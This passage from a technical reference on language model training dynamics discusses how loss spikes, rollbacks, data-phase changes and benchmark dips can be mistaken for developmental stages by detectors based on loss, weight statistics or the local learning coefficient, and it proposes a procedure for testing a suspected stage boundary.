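Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared OPT models of different sizes at the same perplexity rather than the same training step. This works well when training is smooth, but during a spike it would match a model with a much earlier checkpoint that may resemble it only in perplexity.

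Rollbacks create a different problem if a log lists its rows in the order the program wrote them, because the steps repeated after a rollback appear twice. The loss then falls from the height of the spike to its normal level from one row to the next, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. *K2-V2* avoided this by joining only the segments that led to the final model.

A model can change while its loss curve stays smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the slope of the loss the crudest way to find transitions, because most are too small to affect it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights, and finds many breakthroughs that don't show in the average loss.

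### Statistics of weights and representations

Narrow spikes affect the weights less than they affect the loss. By the earlier estimate for K2-65B, a four-step spike can change a typical weight by only about 2%, while a hundred-step spike can change it by almost half. A training map is based on statistics of the weights, so it would probably miss most narrow spikes but could change state after a wide one.

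Van der Wal and colleagues kept their two spiking runs when they fitted the maps and left them out only when they averaged the times at which runs changed state. This was sensible, because they would not have found the abnormal paths if they had removed the two runs at the start.

A rollback can look like such a path if the analysis includes checkpoints from the discarded branch. The weights then appear to jump back to an earlier state, as they did in the failing PolyPythias runs. On the accepted trajectory alone, a rollback that restores the optimizer's state should leave almost no trace in the weights.

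Weight statistics can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Chen and colleagues trace the harmless-looking drift in output scores to a shift shared by all the output embeddings. A detector that tracks the size of the weights might report this shift as a new stage.

Measures of a model's representations can follow the learning rate. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information such as parts of speech from a model's representations. They measured the angle between the directions the probes used at consecutive checkpoints. The angle peaked around step 2,000, at the end of warmup, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. A stage boundary near the peak could reflect the learning rate schedule as much as anything the model had learned.

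### The local learning coefficient

A third kind of detector measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the local learning coefficient (LLC). Let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\delta$ of the loss at a minimum. As $\delta$ approaches zero,

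$$V(\delta)\approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is another number that depends on the shape of the landscape.

For one weight with loss $w^2$, the region with loss below $\delta$ has length $2\delta^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With loss $w^4$, the length is $2\delta^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A low LLC therefore means many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues also treat the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity. The LLC doesn't measure curvature, since $w^2$ and $100w^2$ have the same LLC. A spike that moved a model to a flatter region of the same form, such as from $100w^2$ to $w^2$, would leave the true LLC unchanged.

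The LLC of a real model has to be estimated. The program starts at a checkpoint $w^*$ and takes noisy steps around it, with a pull back toward the start. It then compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss guides the steps. Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 100/ln 100, or about 21.7, for their 3-million-parameter language model. They smoothed the estimates and placed stage boundaries where the curve's slope was close to zero.

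The resulting stages matched changes in what the model could do. Up to step 900, it learned which token tends to follow the current one. It learned common short sequences by step 6,500, and induction heads formed by step 17,000.

The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, though they can't fully explain why. A checkpoint from inside a spike would be harder, because the estimator's noisy steps could easily lead to a lower loss. If the average loss over those steps were 0.5 below the checkpoint's loss, the estimate would be about −11. This error would be obvious because a true LLC is always positive, but a smaller drift could lower the estimate while leaving it positive, which could look like a real simplification of the model.

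One low estimate on a rising curve also creates a peak followed by a trough. Both have zero slope, so the detector would report two boundaries with a stage of falling LLC between them. In the language model, the LLC really did fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds, which is evidence that this fall was not an artifact.

More smoothing would remove a single bad estimate, but a wide spike could affect several checkpoints in a row. Hoogland and colleagues also warn that the boundaries depend on the smoothing and the interval between checkpoints.

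Deleting the high-loss checkpoints may not be enough, because the loss landscape around the weights can change before the loss rises. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) measured how far the weights could move before the loss rose steeply. In a quiet part of one run, the distances on the two sides were about 0.0007 and 0.0008. Ten steps before the peak of a spike, they had shrunk to about 0.000002 and 0.000004, less than the average step length, while the loss was still tiny. Language model pretraining may not show the same early change, because its loss does not get close to zero as it did in that run.

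### Noise or a change of course

The case for discarding spikes is strongest when they are narrow. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes continued pretraining on text and biological sequences and structures. The loss recovered from several spikes within a few steps, and checkpoints before and after each prominent spike had similar validation losses. The developers concluded that the spikes were local disturbances that had not damaged the models' representations. If the same is true of the flagship's 154 accepted pretraining episodes, a detector that marked every rise and fall would report 308 boundaries that don't correspond to changes in training stage.

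The argument for keeping spikes is that a normal loss afterwards can hide a different solution. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* suggests that some spikes mark moves between regions of the landscape that lead to different solutions. In small networks trained on the full dataset at every step, it found four outcomes:

- Training and test loss both resumed their decline.
- The test loss fell quickly after having been high.
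- The training loss kept falling while the test loss stalled.
- Neither loss recovered.

In the two middle cases, the training loss alone would not show what changed. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) also found that networks with spikes ended farther from their starting weights and showed more condensation, in which neurons become alike and the network is effectively simpler. But the networks with spikes also had a higher learning rate, which could explain both differences.

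The two positions differ on whether a run returns to the path it would have taken without the spike. A detector can safely ignore the spike if the run does return, but otherwise the spike may be the most important event in the run, even if the loss recovers completely.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, developed a way to test this. They made two copies of a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same batches with the same random choices. They then mixed the final weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, as one could do with the K2-65B pairs, and measured the loss barrier:

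$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

If both networks have a loss of 2.0 but averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 2.6, the barrier between them is at least 0.6, and they have settled in different regions of the loss landscape.

Kwok and colleagues used random noise or one extra gradient step to change the weights in copies of a model during training. Very early on, changing a single weight was enough to separate the copies. This sensitivity fell quickly, but larger changes still separated them later. Late, narrow spikes are therefore the safest to ignore, while wide spikes are worth checking whenever they happen. This is only a guide, because a real spike, unlike these changes, pushes the weights repeatedly in directions where the loss is steep.

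The result also complicates the idea of a normal training path, because if changing one weight early on can redirect a run, so can a rounding difference after a restart. Showing that spiked and healthy runs go through the same stages in the same order would be enough for a stage detector, even if their final weights differ.

### Boundaries made by the training procedure

Some of the clearest breaks in a loss curve come from changes that the developers made. The table uses the losses that *K2-Horizon* reports for the flagship.

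| Boundary | Loss before | Loss after | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining phase 1 to phase 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | New data, no optimizer state, second warmup |
| Phase 2 to mid-training stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.81 | New data, longer texts, averaged checkpoints |
| Mid-training stage 1 to stage 2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | Longer texts |
| Mid-training stage 2 to stage 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | Longer texts |

The first rise is about 18 times the ordinary noise in the loss. If someone joined the logs of the two phases, the K2 team's spike detector would flag this rise as a spike. The detector's rolling median would stay at the old level until the new phase filled half the window, so the false spike would last for more than 2,000 steps.

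New data probably caused most of the rise. Phase 2 started with the final weights of phase 1, and the first 100 steps of its warmup add up to only about five steps at the full learning rate. The weights had little chance to change, yet the average loss was already 1.10.

The text also changed at the drops in the next two rows, which could otherwise look like breakthroughs. Mid-training also started from an average of four checkpoints, so the weights jumped to values that no single training step had produced. A detector based on weight statistics could mark a boundary at that jump as well.

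Changing the batch size can also cause a spike. In *COPUS*, the learning rate rises with the batch size, and the loss then spikes briefly because Adam's second moment lags.

### Benchmark drops without a loss spike

Benchmark scores can drop even when the training loss is smooth. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There was no matching loss spike. Both scores were higher at the next evaluated checkpoint than before the drop. The flagship model had similar but smaller dips on two other benchmarks late in mid-training.

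The cause is unknown. The checkpoint may be faulty, or the evaluation may contain an error. The model might also have briefly changed its answer format in a way the scoring program didn't recognize. This is plausible because the training data at that stage included conversations and agent tasks. Evaluating the checkpoint again and reading its answers would help distinguish these explanations.

A stage detector could easily mistake the recovery for a breakthrough. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell by 28 points and then rose by at least as much, so the formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* would give the lowest-scoring checkpoint a value of at least 56 and mark it as a breakthrough.

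### A procedure for testing a suspected boundary

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Mark spike episodes with the local z-score, using the loss at every step.
2. Check the log for restarts, rollbacks, and changes to the data, batch size, learning rate, optimizer or architecture.
3. Use only checkpoints from the accepted trajectory, and study erased branches separately.
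4. Compare checkpoints from well before and well after the episode on the same held-out text. Check whether they differ more than two checkpoints the same distance apart in a quiet stretch.
5. Accept the boundary as a stage only if it recurs with other seeds or in a replay without the spike.

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a gap of 100 steps on each side of the spike is a reasonable minimum, because Adam's second moment covers only about the last twenty steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the later checkpoint should come several thousand steps after it.

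The second check is still necessary when a boundary recurs across seeds. Every PolyPythias run had the same learning-rate schedule, so a change caused by the end of warmup would appear in all of them. A lasting change that appears only in runs that spiked should stay in the record as a departure from the normal path.

The flagship's one-step spike to a loss of 1.07 was on the accepted trajectory. One step could move a weight by only about 0.00014, the flagship's learning rate. A detector should ignore this step unless the fourth check shows an unusual difference.

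The wide flagship spike that peaked at 5.4 had not recovered when its branch ended, so there is no later checkpoint for the fourth check. But the replay went through the same steps without a spike, so the episode is not a stage in the finished model's development. The erased branch is still useful for studying failures.

The phase change recorded in the log explains this break. Testing the last phase 1 checkpoint and an early phase 2 checkpoint on the same text would show how much of the rise came from the new data. The team trained the flagship only once, so the fifth check would require a new run that continues on the old data. Until then, it is safer to analyse the two phases separately than to call the boundary a stage.

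### What widely spaced checkpoints miss

If a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a four-step spike has a 0.4% chance of containing one, and a 151-step spike has about a 15% chance.

Comparing the checkpoints on either side of a narrow spike reveals little, because nearly all the steps between them are ordinary. If the gradients are pure noise, Adam moves a typical weight by about 32 times the learning rate over 1,000 steps. Four full-sized steps in one direction would move it by only four times the learning rate, which would be hard to distinguish from that normal drift. A 151-step spike could move it by about 150 times the learning rate, which would be much easier to see.

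Widely spaced checkpoints also obscure the order of events. If a spike happens at step 10,400 and an ability appears at step 10,700, checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 11,000 show only that the ability appeared somewhere between them. The step-by-step loss log shows when the spike happened but not when the ability appeared.

If a run didn't save the weights and optimizer state just before a spike, an exact replay can recover them, as *Beyond Quadratic Loss* did. Replaying 1,000 steps of a 410M PolyPythias model would take about ten hours on one A100 GPU at 45% of its peak speed, and would require the original batches and the optimizer state at the starting step. For larger models, rounding differences between GPUs make an exact replay harder, and the spike may not happen again.
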